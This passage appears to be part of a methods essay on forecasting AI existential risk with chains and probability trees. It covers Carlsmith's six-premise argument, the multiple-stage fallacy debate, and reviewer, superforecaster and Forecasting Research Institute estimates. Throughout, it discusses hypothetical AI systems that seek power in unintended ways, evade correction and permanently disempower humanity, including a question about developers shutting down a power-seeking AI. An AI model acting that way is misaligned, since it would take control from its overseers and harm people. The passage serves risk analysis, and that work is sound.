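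Earlier answers can also influence later ones. In *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016) studied surveys that experts fill in online or in a workbook without an interviewer. They added two anchors from previous answers to a model of this kind, and found that anchoring persisted even with a carefully designed questionnaire. Someone who fills in a tree from top to bottom in one sitting faces much the same problem. Filling it in again later in a different order would at least show whether the order matters.

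### When does a pin help?

Pinning a branch stops the numbers beneath it, and any bias in them, from affecting the root. If the user suspects that she put 50% on the internal-model split only because it had two sides, she can pin the single-AI branch to keep that number from affecting the root. This works best when she has a value for the branch from another source, such as a careful forecast by someone who knows the subject well.

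If a user pins the branch at whatever value feels right, she may only move the bias from the weights below the branch to the branch itself. She is still answering a yes/no question, whether a catastrophe would happen in a single-AI world, so the bias again pulls her estimate toward 50%. Suppose she believes the risk is 17.8%. If the bias moves her estimate 30% of the way to 50%, she will pin the branch at 27.5%. The same pull on the two weights below the branch would have raised its calculated value only to 19.1%, if she had judged the leaf risks accurately. So a user who feels that 17.8% is too low and 30% is about right may have noticed a danger missing from the tree, or she may just be giving a number closer to 50% because the question is vaguer.

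Neither method would help her much if she had the same bias about the leaf risks. With a 30% pull on those as well as on the weights, the branch's calculated value would be 28.4%, about the same as the biased pin.

If the commenter calculates the pin with her own tree, the bias can also move into that tree. In the treaty example, a 30% chance of a treaty gave a pin of 29.5%. If she gave the treaty 50% because she had no better idea, the pin would be 22.5%, and the equal shares would be in a split that nobody else looking at the map could see.

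Pinning a branch can also increase the effect of errors in the weights above it. In the worked tree, before the user pins the single-AI branch, a 30% pull on the top two weights lowers the root from 10.1% to 9.4%. With the branch pinned at 30%, the same pull lowers the root from 15.2% to 13.9%, about twice as large a change. A user who pins a branch to avoid a doubtful split should therefore take more care over the weights that lead to it.

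## Do long chains of steps make AI risk look too small?

Each uncertain step lowers a chain's final probability, so critics worry that anyone can make a catastrophe look improbable by listing enough steps. Much of the debate is about Joe Carlsmith's six-step chain, which Noetel's app is based on.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examined one way that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He focused on "APS" (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems, which make plans, understand what they could gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. He split the scenario into a chain of premises and gave each one a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

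| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great harm, such as over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
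| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith was not confident in these numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised it above 10%.

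### The same argument in three steps

Carlsmith wrote that if people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, adding premises will generally lower the final estimate. To check for this, he restated the argument with only three premises: APS systems become possible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones (35%), and the unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). He also reversed both the original and the shorter version, so that he estimated the chance of things going well at each step.

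| Version | Probabilities | Implied risk |
|---|---|---|
| Six premises, going badly | 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40%, 95% | 5.1% |
| Three premises, going badly | 65%, 35%, 20% | 4.6% |
| Six premises, going well | 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60%, 5% | 5.1% |
| Three premises, going well | 35%, 65%, 80% | 4.6% |

The last two rows add no evidence. Every number in them is 100% minus its counterpart in the first two, so the totals had to agree.

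The shorter chain is a slightly better test. If length had been lowering Carlsmith's estimate, halving the number of premises should have raised it, but the total fell a little. Even a small fall is inconsistent, because the three-premise version drops the requirement for strong incentives. It therefore covers every catastrophe in the six-premise version, and possibly some others, so it can't be less likely. Changing the 20% to 23% would remove the contradiction, and that change is well within the rounding of numbers like these.

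But Carlsmith already knew the answer from the long version when he filled in the short one, and was trying to keep the two consistent. He doubted that the exercise did much to remove bias, since he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. A more informative test would give the two versions to different people, as Fischhoff and colleagues did with their trees of reasons why a car won't start.

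### What if the first two premises come true?

Companies now spend billions of dollars a year trying to build capable AI agents, so many people would put the second premise much closer to 100% than Carlsmith did, and some would do the same for the first. If we set both to 100%, the remaining four premises multiply to 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or 9.9%.

Carlsmith's later estimate of more than 10% is higher than this, so certainty about the first two premises can't explain the whole increase. He must also have become more pessimistic about a later premise or given more weight to routes outside the chain.

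If the first two premises come true, we should re-estimate the later ones, even though Carlsmith's estimates for them already assume the first two. His 40% for the third premise is an average over all the ways that APS systems could become possible by 2070, and anyone who sees it happen learns which way it happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these systems are equally likely to arrive before or after 2045, and that the third premise has a probability of 50% if they come early and 30% if they come late. The average is 40%, but if they come early, the right figure is 50%, and the total is about 12% instead of 9.9%.

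An early arrival would also leave more years before 2070 for the remaining steps to happen. But the first such systems might be easier to align than Carlsmith expected, in which case the total should fall.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

The best-known attack on chains comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, advises people never to estimate a probability by listing stages and multiplying. He sees three problems:

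- People don't properly assume that the earlier stages have happened. Even those who know they should do this find it hard to update far enough on something they are only imagining.
- They overlook other routes to the same outcome, so some of the stages they list aren't really necessary.
- They prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list will make almost anything look unlikely. (A motivated sceptic will also be tempted to make the list longer.)

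Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, which comes to 1.6%. Silver rounded this to 2%. By March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages, and prediction markets put his chance of winning the nomination at 74%, compared with 25% by Silver's numbers. The market price implied a chance of something like 90% at one of the two remaining stages and 80% at the other. Yudkowsky points out that those figures would have sounded very overconfident without a market price to support them.

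Silver's sixth and last stage, a fight at the convention, also turned out to be unnecessary. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid one.

Comparing 74% with 25% is a little unfair to Silver. His 25% was conditional only on Trump getting through four stages, whereas the market price in March also reflected how Trump had done it and which rivals were left. Suppose half of the ways of getting through would have left Trump with a 74% chance and the other half with a 30% chance. The right conditional probability in August would then have been 52%. That is still about twice Silver's figure, so he probably did update too little, but by less than the market price suggests.

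*We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes Silver as later saying that 2% or 5% had been too low, and that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". By that standard, the chain's estimate was too low by a factor of six to ten. In the account that The Advocate quotes, the main mistake was using educated guesses for the early odds instead of a statistical model. Silver didn't attribute the low estimate to multiplying stages. According to Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016), he also noted that it is hard to judge a forecast by a single nomination. If someone gives each of 50 unrelated long shots a 2% chance, we should expect one of them to succeed.

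Yudkowsky's other example is Jeff Kaufman's estimate, in around 30 steps, of the chance that cryonics will work, meaning that people frozen after death will one day be revived. A reader who partly agreed with Yudkowsky noticed that Kaufman's numbers gave only about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen successfully and stay frozen. If that happened, it would need some explanation, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry. Somebody would then also be more likely to develop the technology for reviving people, so most of the later steps should get higher probabilities. Making that kind of adjustment 30 times is hard.

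Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had wanted cryonics to work, and that before building the model he had chosen a threshold above which he would sign up. He still thinks that going through the steps is better than guessing at one large uncertain thing, partly because it guards against the planning fallacy, the tendency to assume that plans will go smoothly. But he had also produced a second version of the model, in which he removed steps he thought very likely to succeed and cut most of the probability he had given to unlisted problems. So the first version does seem to have included too many modest chances of failure.

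### How much do middling numbers matter?

Small changes to each step have a large effect on a chain of six.

| Probability of each step | Probability of all six |
|---|---|
| 99% | 94% |
| 95% | 74% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 50% | 1.6% |

Someone who believes 95% at every step, but says 80% because it sounds more modest, will report 26% when her beliefs imply 74%.

A pull towards the middle is only certain to lower the total if every step is likely. It lowers probabilities above 50% and raises those below it, and Carlsmith's chain has both. Suppose his first five numbers came from moving his real beliefs 30% of the way towards 50%. The sixth, 95%, stays the same because a pull that strong can't produce an answer above 85%. Undoing the pull raises the 65% figures to 71% and the 80% to 93%, but lowers both 40% figures to 36%. The total rises from 5.1% to 5.7%.

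A tendency to choose middling probabilities is therefore a poor explanation for Carlsmith's low total. A critic who thinks the risk is much higher has to argue that the two 40% estimates are too low, which is a disagreement about AI alignment and how far power-seeking would spread, not about the use of a long chain of steps.

In a mixture tree, the same pull toward the middle on the leaf risks makes a low total too high. In the worked tree, it more than doubled the final estimate. Someone who tends to give middling answers might therefore seem optimistic about AI risk when using Carlsmith's chain and pessimistic when using Herrington's map.

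### Five stages and 2.6%

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog used a chain to argue against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares whose title states its thesis. The chain has five stages, each of which could prevent disaster if the earlier ones haven't. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, wrote a detailed reply.

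| What might save us | Chance that it does | Chance that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 30% |
| Better alignment methods make them safe | 70% | 30% |
| They give themselves away in a near miss, and we shut them down | 60% | 40% |
| They are unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 80% |

Multiplying the last column gives 2.6%, which the Bulldog still regards as an appalling risk. He denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy, saying he had explicitly assumed at each stage that the earlier ones had failed. He pointed out that people make the opposite mistake, the conjunction fallacy, when they fail to multiply all the probabilities that an argument depends on.

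Harms agrees that reasoning in stages is sometimes useful, but accuses the Bulldog of all three errors Yudkowsky describes. The most specific charge is double counting. By the third stage, ordinary training has already failed to make the AI safe, yet the Bulldog's reasons for optimism at that stage include much the same methods, such as steering the AI's drives with reinforcement learning and training it in many environments. Harms would merge the two stages into one with a 91% chance of success.

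Merging the two stages at 91% leaves the total risk at 2.6%, since it only replaces 0.3 × 0.3 with 0.09. The total would change if the Bulldog considered the merged stage directly and found 91% too high. At 80%, for example, the total risk would be 5.8%.

This example of a proper update uses invented numbers. Suppose alignment has a 60% chance of being easy and a 40% chance of being hard. Any one set of methods has a 90% chance of working if alignment is easy and a 40% chance if it is hard, or 70% on average. Suppose the first set fails. Failure is less likely if alignment is easy, so the chance that it is easy drops from 60% to 20%. The second set then has only a 50% chance of working, which raises the Bulldog's total from 2.6% to 4.3%. He could have remembered that ordinary training had failed and still missed this update because he didn't ask why it failed.

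Harms first took the Bulldog's "RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback) to mean only that technique. In a correction in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a later version of the reply, Harms accepts that the Bulldog used it as shorthand for current alignment methods in general. This weakens Harms's objection that the technique plays only a small part in modern training. It arguably makes the double counting worse, because if the second stage covers all current methods, all of them have failed by the third stage.

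Updating doesn't always raise the risk. If AI systems had resisted every attempt to align them, people might have seen more alarming behaviour and be readier to shut them down, so the fourth stage could deserve a probability above 60%. Harms thinks it deserves much less. For a shutdown to save us, the AI must be frightening, and people must notice, band together against it, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. If each of these has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is about 33%. Replacing 60% with 33% in the Bulldog's chain raises the risk to 4.4%.

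Harms uses a chain of five steps, each with a fairly modest probability, to make something look unlikely. The argument may well be good, but it is open to the same objection as the Bulldog's.

Chains can also make a catastrophe look too likely, and Harms gives an example. Suppose that humanity has to survive superintelligent AI in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years. Someone with no particular opinion about a year like 2093 might give survival a 99% chance, which sounds confident but implies a 63% chance of extinction within the century if applied to every year. A person who thinks the chance of extinction over the century is 5% would have to give survival a 99.95% chance each year. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the same problem with lists of alternative dangers. If six independent routes to a catastrophe each have a probability of 2%, the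 total is 11%, but anyone who rounds each up to 10% will get 47%.

Harms suggests replacing the five stages with two: whether we build superintelligence, and whether things turn out fine if we do. The Bulldog's numbers imply a 90% chance that we build it and a 97% chance that we'd then avoid this kind of disaster. Harms considers anyone above 95% on the second question overconfident or uninformed. The Bulldog might defend 97%, in which case the five stages haven't misled him. If the figure looks too high to him once it's written down, he should work out which stage produced it.

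### Other routes to the same catastrophe

A chain gives the probability that the catastrophe happens by way of every listed step. To get the probability that it happens at all, we have to divide by the share of catastrophes that take that route:

P(catastrophe) = P(all the steps and catastrophe) / P(all the steps, given catastrophe)

Carlsmith accepts that his 5% is a lower bound for this reason. Somebody might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or deploy a dangerous one by accident. A less sophisticated system might also seek power. He suggested adding a percentage point or two for such cases, which implies that all six premises would hold in between 72% and 84% of catastrophes from power-seeking AI.

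Defenders of chains can argue that the share of catastrophes in which every step holds is usually high, because the conclusion nearly implies the steps. If AI systems have permanently disempowered humanity by seeking power, then powerful AI must have been possible, and some of it must have sought power on a large scale. That leaves only Carlsmith's second and third premises that could plausibly be false if the catastrophe happens. For routes outside the chain to raise his estimate from 5% to 20% on their own, at least one premise would have to be false in about three-quarters of these catastrophes, which is hard to believe.

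The claim that long chains make AI risk look too small is easier to believe if the root covers more kinds of catastrophe. Carlsmith's root covers only catastrophes from misaligned AI that seeks power, and the Bulldog's 2.6% has a similar limit. Harms lists several dangers outside the Bulldog's chain, including people who use AI to commit an atrocity, one rogue system among many safe ones, and a gradual loss of human influence as AI outcompetes us. The Bulldog had separately given about 8% to misuse. If the two figures don't overlap, his total for AI catastrophes is nearly 11%, and the five stages account for about a quarter of it. Quoting the 2.6% as his p(doom) leaves out the other routes to catastrophe, which is the second mistake Yudkowsky describes.

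### Errors of logic and claims about people

Treating a chain's result as the whole risk when other routes exist is a logical error, and so is multiplying probabilities that aren't conditional on the earlier steps. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) restates Carlsmith's six premises as unconditional claims. This causes no problem there, because Thorstad examines whether there are good arguments for the premises and doesn't multiply anything. But someone who assigned probabilities to the unconditional premises and multiplied them would get a very wrong answer.

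For instance, Carlsmith gives a 40% probability that AI disempowers humanity in this way if the earlier premises are true. The unconditional probability on his numbers is 5.4%, because this would hardly happen unless those premises were true. If each premise requires the ones before it, the six unconditional probabilities are the running products in the first table. Multiplying them together gives 0.0026%, which is about 2,000 times too low.

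Thorstad also points out that the leading arguments for the third and fourth premises both rest on the idea that power is useful for achieving a wide range of goals. Someone who accepts the third premise for that reason has already accepted much of the case for the fourth. Carlsmith allowed for this connection, writing that the fourth premise becomes a lot more likely once we assume the second and third. Whether his 65% for the fourth premise is high enough to reflect the connection is a matter of judgment that the product rule can't settle.

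Yudkowsky's other criticisms are claims about how people think, and the evidence for them is uneven. Experiments on partition dependence support the claim that people's estimates on yes/no questions are pulled towards 50%, though the strength of the effect varies a great deal. His only evidence that people update too little on imagined events is the examples of Silver and Kaufman, which he chose because they seemed to illustrate the mistake. To test this claim properly, researchers would need to ask many people how likely B would be if A happened, then ask them again in the cases where A did happen, before anything else had changed.

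Readers of Yudkowsky's post disagreed about whether chains of steps usually give estimates that are too low. One saw no particular evidence that the mistake was common, and worried more about overconfidence in flimsy models. Another, who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting research programme, remembered the top forecasters using such chains all the time. That is only one person's recollection, and good forecasters may have been accurate for other reasons, but it counts against telling everyone to stop using them.

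Carlsmith's main defence is that a direct estimate can hide how many things have to be true. Suppose someone directly estimates the risk of his scenario by 2070 at 50%, then accepts his probabilities for the first two premises, which multiply to 52%. She must then be 96% sure that the other four premises are all true if the first two are. She may have good reasons to be that confident, but she could easily have said "50%" without noticing that her estimate required such confidence.

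## What happened when forecasters filled in trees for AI risk?

Open Philanthropy, the foundation Carlsmith worked for, asked twelve reviewers to estimate the probability of each of his six premises. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked 21 superforecasters, people with a strong record of forecasting short-term questions, to do the same. Most of them also gave an overall probability of catastrophe, so we can multiply each person's six probabilities and compare the product with their overall estimate.

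### The reviewers of Carlsmith's report

Nine reviewers gave a number for every premise, and Nate Soares condensed the argument into three premises of his own.

| Reviewer | Premises multiplied | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Anonymous engineer | 2.3% | 2% |
| Christian Tarsney | 3.5% | 3.5% |
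| Neel Nanda | 9% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 11% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 30% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% |
| Nate Soares | 77% | More than 77% |

The highest estimate is almost four million times the lowest, which is Thorstad's. His estimate is so small mainly because he gave 0.1% to the third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, and 0.5% to the fifth, that humanity permanently loses power.

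Eight of the ten overall estimates roughly match the product, most likely because the reviewers multiplied to get them. Those eight can't be used to test whether a chain gives a lower number than a direct judgment would. Only the two most pessimistic reviewers gave overall estimates above their product, and both blamed the multiple-stage fallacy. Kokotajlo, in a comment on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, says his real view is somewhat more pessimistic than his six stages imply. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, says his 77% is a bit too low, partly because some catastrophes wouldn't quite satisfy all three of his premises.

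We can test Kokotajlo's direct estimate of 65% with a check that Carlsmith recommends. Kokotajlo gave the first two premises 77% and 90%, which multiply to 69%. If all the catastrophes he expects involve all six premises being true, the other four must have a joint probability of 94% to reach 65%, but his numbers for them multiply to 63%. So he must either expect many catastrophes by other routes or think that at least one of his six numbers is too low.

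Lifland also suspected that the structure pushes estimates down. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he objects that it has forecasters consider how we might fail to avoid a catastrophe, rather than how we might reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. His overall estimate still equals the product of his probabilities for the six premises, so if he corrected for the bias, he did so within those probabilities, where nobody else can see the correction.

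Multiplying the probabilities can also show a reviewer which disagreement changes the estimate most. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) says his two main disagreements with Carlsmith are about whether misaligned AI would be corrected before it disempowers humanity, and whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe. He thinks rival AI systems, governments and armies would keep a misaligned system in check, much as countries and companies now restrain each other. Carlsmith replies that humans compete with one another too, and chimpanzees still have no say in what happens. But the biggest numerical difference is about timing. Aschenbrenner gave a 25% chance that the relevant AI becomes possible by 2070, while Carlsmith gave 65%. That difference lowers Aschenbrenner's total by a factor of 2.6, compared with 2 for disempowerment and 1.9 for catastrophe.

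### The superforecasters' answers

The 21 superforecasters first worked alone, in September 2022. Thirteen of their overall estimates match or nearly match the product of the probabilities they gave for the premises. One forecaster reported 0.000002%, which is unlikely to be an intuitive guess. Four other sets of answers can't be compared this way because, for example, a premise is missing or the overall estimate is "20% or around 0%".

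That leaves four people whose two figures clearly differ.

| Premises multiplied | Overall estimate | Answer to the fifth premise |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 12% | 20% |
| 2.8% | 5% | 20% |
| 0.4% | 15% | 15% |
| 0.007% | 5% | 5% |

Three of the four overall estimates are above the product, as critics of long chains would expect. But in the two cases with the largest gaps, the person's overall estimate is the same as their answer to the fifth premise. These two people probably answered that premise with the overall probability that AI disempowers humanity, instead of the probability that it does so if the first four premises are true. If so, their products are far too low because they misread a conditional question, which is a different danger of chains from reluctance to give high probabilities.

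Good Judgment also asked each forecaster whether the product differed from a direct estimate, and in which direction, but only after the forecaster had worked through all six premises. A better test would collect the direct estimate first.

Comparing medians does not reliably show whether chains give answers that are too low, because the gap changed direction between rounds. In the first round, the product of the medians was higher than the median overall estimate. The superforecasters then discussed their answers on a shared platform, others joined them, and Good Judgment took a final set of medians in May 2023. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, notes that the final medians multiply to about 0.2%, while the median overall estimate was 1%.

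| | September 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Medians of the six premises, multiplied | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Median overall estimate | 0.3% | 1% |

The median of a set of products needn't equal the product of the medians. Suppose three people estimate two steps, and give 10% and 90%, 90% and 10%, and 50% and 50%. Multiplying each person's estimates gives 9%, 9% and 25%, so the median result is 9%. The median for each step is 50%, and multiplying those medians gives 25%. Each person's estimates are coherent, and the gap comes only from how we combined them.

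The final medians better show where the superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith. They were more worried than he was about the first three premises (80%, 90% and 58%) and less worried about the last three (25%, 5% and 40%). Their first four probabilities multiply to about a 10% chance that misaligned AI does over a trillion dollars of damage, close to Carlsmith's 13.5%. The two sides disagreed much more about whether humanity would then recover control. The superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the damage would grow into permanent disempowerment, one-eighth of Carlsmith's 40%.

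Carlsmith updated only somewhat in the forecasters' direction because he found their written arguments unpersuasive. He also regards the sixth premise, whether losing power to such AI would be an existential catastrophe, as largely a question of ethics. He seems right about that, which is a reason to leave such a premise out of a forecast or ask about it separately.

The superforecasters also gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%, which is higher than the 1% they gave Carlsmith's scenario. The estimates are compatible because the question about catastrophe by 2200 allows 130 more years and covers any loss of control over AI.

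### A tree of things to watch for

Carlsmith's premises describe a single path to disaster. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute wanted nodes that people could check along the way, so that forecasters would know what to watch for. Their root event was the human population falling below 5,000 before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause.

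The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. They first asked each interviewee for their probability of the root event. They then asked for events, often in 2030, 2050 and 2070, that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability a lot. They promised $1,000 to anyone whose idea became one of the most valuable questions.

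A writing team turned the ideas into 75 questions with precise rules for settling them. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and colleagues of the researchers, standing in for worried experts, also gave quick answers. The researchers used both sets of answers to choose a shorter list. The same superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. Eleven experts answered random selections from the shorter list.

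Each question works like a split in a mixture tree, between worlds where the event happens and worlds where it doesn't.

### How much is a question worth?

A question is informative if the forecaster expects its answer to change her mind. McCaslin and colleagues call this "value of information", though in decision analysis the term usually means how much knowing the answer would improve a person's choices. Their version measures only changes in belief.

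Let p be the forecaster's current probability for the root, and q what it would become after she learns the answer. The size of the change is:

D = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if q equals p. The value of a question about an event C averages D over the two possible answers:

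value of information = P(C) × D(if C happens) + P(not C) × D(if C doesn't happen)

The most the forecaster could learn is whether the root event will happen. If she gives that event probability p, the expected value of learning this is −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p). Dividing the question's value by this maximum gives the share of her uncertainty that she expects the answer to remove.

One superforecaster, for example, gave a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would be stopping large numbers of people from voting, travelling, using their money or the internet, or getting certain homes or jobs. If this happened, the forecaster's probability of extinction would rise from 0.1% to 10%.

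- If the event happens, D is 0.367.
- If it doesn't, the probability of extinction falls to 0.05%, and D is 0.00015.
- The value is 0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015, or about 0.00198.
- The maximum for someone at 0.1% is 0.0079, so the question is worth 25% of the maximum.

Suppose another forecaster also starts at 0.1%, gives the event an 18% chance, and would only double her estimate if it happened. The question is worth about 1.2% of the maximum to her. She thinks the event is far more likely than the first forecaster does, but it would change her estimate much less.

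### What the superforecasters found informative

The table shows the five highest-scoring questions from the interviews and, in the last row, a popular question from forecasting platforms. The risk multiple is how many times more likely extinction would become, on average, if the event happened.

| Event | Average probability | Risk multiple | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and experts judge the response ineffective | 6% | 23 | 6.3% |
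| AI stops many people from voting, travelling and so on by 2030 | 16% | 13 | 3.6% |
| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years before 2030 | 33% | 2.5 | 1.7% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI by 2050 because it seeks power | 38% | 2.4 | 1.6% |
| Experts in 2030 expect extinction-level pathogens to be feasible and fairly cheap soon | 39% | 1.9 | 1.4% |
| An AI passes a demanding version of the Turing test before 2030 | 43% | 1.1 | 0.3% |

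Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular platform questions (p = .025). Among questions that resolve later, the ratio was eleven, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison were more informative than all ten platform questions.

The comparison favours the interview questions in two ways. The same eight superforecasters had already rated all 75 questions quickly, and most of those that reached the main survey were there because these forecasters, or the colleagues standing in for experts, had scored them highly. The researchers chose the platform questions for their popularity, and people often follow a question because its subject interests them, whether or not it is informative about extinction. The result therefore supports interviewing and then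 filtering, but it doesn't show that an average idea from an expert interview is nine times better.

Even the best question removes only about 6% of the uncertainty on average, and one person's strong opinion had a large effect on that average. The forecaster in the worked example accounts for most of the 3.6% in the second row of the table. The other seven must average about 0.5%, and their average risk multiple was about 1, so the 13-fold increase in the table reflects one person's view. After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference between any two questions in the main survey.

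Guessing which questions would inform someone else also proved hard. Before surveying the experts, the researchers asked five colleagues who knew the experts' views well to pick the questions the experts would value. For questions about 2030, the colleagues' ratings had a strong negative correlation with the experts' ratings. The experts ranked a question about AI systems that buy goods and services by themselves second of seven, though it had been randomly picked for the survey from the bottom half of the list.

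### Why the averages disagree

The 23-fold and 13-fold figures show why we can't judge a question from average answers alone. McCaslin and colleagues warn in a footnote that we can't reproduce their average information values from their average updates, because they calculated each person's information value before averaging.

An invented example shows why. Two forecasters both put the root at 10% and give an event a 50% chance. One would raise their estimate to 19% if the event happened and lower it to 1% if it didn't, and the other would do the reverse. The average of their estimates would stay at 10% either way, but each expects to learn a lot from the event, about 17% of the maximum.

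The experts' answers show a less extreme version of this. One question was whether, in 2070, there would still be no AI system with both general abilities and good evidence of alignment. On average, the experts gave this a 46% chance and said they would raise their risk estimates by a factor of 1.5 if it happened. A single person with those average views and the experts' average starting estimate of 17% would get about 5% of the maximum value from the question, while the experts' individual values averaged 14.7% of the maximum.

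Someone who wants to know how worried a group will be after an event needs the average update, while someone choosing what to investigate needs the average of the individual values. Drawing a group's tree from average updates, as the researchers did for the experts, hides the questions on which people would change their estimates in opposite directions.

### The check on each forecaster's answers

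Forecasters in the main survey gave only three numbers for each question: the probability of the root, the probability of the event, and the probability of the root if the event happens. The law of total probability then determines the fourth:

P(root | not C) = (P(root) − P(C) × P(root | C)) / (1 − P(C))

The branch where C doesn't happen can't contribute a negative probability, so the overall estimate must be at least P(C) × P(root | C). The survey software checked this and prompted anyone who broke the rule to revise. For example, someone who puts extinction at 1% can't give an event a 30% chance and also put extinction at 4% if that event happens, because that branch alone would contribute 1.2 percentage points.

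Answers can pass the check and still be strange. If she lowers the 4% to 3%, the branch contributes 0.9 points and her answers are coherent, but they imply that extinction would be only 0.14% likely if the event didn't happen. Her estimate would have to fall to about a seventh of its original value in that case, and she was never asked whether it would. Asking her for this fourth number directly and comparing it with the calculated one would have caught the problem.

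Forecasters gave their overall estimate first. That estimate was held fixed, and the value of the missing branch was calculated from it. In a mixture tree, the overall estimate is normally calculated from the branches instead.

### Sixteen scenarios

A follow-up survey did run in the usual direction, from the branches to the total. Seven of the superforecasters considered four of the most informative questions together. Each of the four events could either happen or not, which made sixteen mutually exclusive scenarios. The forecasters gave each scenario a weight and a risk, and the researchers showed them the total risk these implied. Of these exercises, this survey is the closest to Herrington's map.

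The group's estimate of extinction risk rose to 0.94%, compared with 0.25% in the main survey. Five of the seven hadn't changed their totals. The other two had roughly quadrupled theirs, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. Filling in a detailed tree may have revealed dangers they had overlooked, but at least seven months had passed since the main survey, and McCaslin and colleagues point out that events during that time could also explain the change. They had no comparison group who gave a new direct estimate without the tree.

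Some of the rise comes from how the researchers averaged the forecasts. They averaged the weights and the risks separately before multiplying them, which gave the published 0.94%. Based on the reported changes, the seven individual totals average at most about 0.8%. Averaging separately raises the total when people who think a scenario is less likely tend to think it more dangerous, as with the forecaster who gave AI restrictions on voting and travel a tiny chance but a huge effect.

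The tree still shows what would worry this group. Their estimate would rise to 10.7 times its current value, or about 10%, if all four events happened, and fall to 0.3 times its current value if none did. Even in the worst scenario built from their own best questions, these superforecasters would be less worried than the average expert in the study already was.

### Does a warning make things worse?

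On average, the experts who considered AI restrictions on voting and travel thought these restrictions would nearly double the risk of extinction. This surprised a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, because such a shock might push governments and companies to take the danger seriously.

A warning raises the estimated risk because it is evidence that AI is dangerous, but it may also lower the estimate by provoking a useful response. A conditional probability combines both effects. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that they may have doubted that this kind of event would provoke a strong response or that society could easily recover from it. In an earlier project, a largely overlapping group said that a series of increasingly deadly or destructive incidents would make them less worried about the long run. Two nodes that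 both look like "warning shots" can therefore shift the same people's estimates in opposite directions, so forecasters need to word a node as carefully as they estimate its probability.

### Where worried and sceptical forecasters part ways

The earlier project was the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, which provided the crux about dangerous-capability tests discussed in the third section. It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks in 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments weren't why they changed their forecasts. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding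 doesn't explain the gap.

Nor does the arrival of powerful AI, the first step in most chains. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. If they exchanged those numbers, neither side's total would noticeably change. The disagreement is about later steps:

- how long it takes AI to get from there to far beyond human abilities in every relevant domain
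- how often AI systems develop goals that could lead to extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain hard even for an advanced AI
- how well society would respond.

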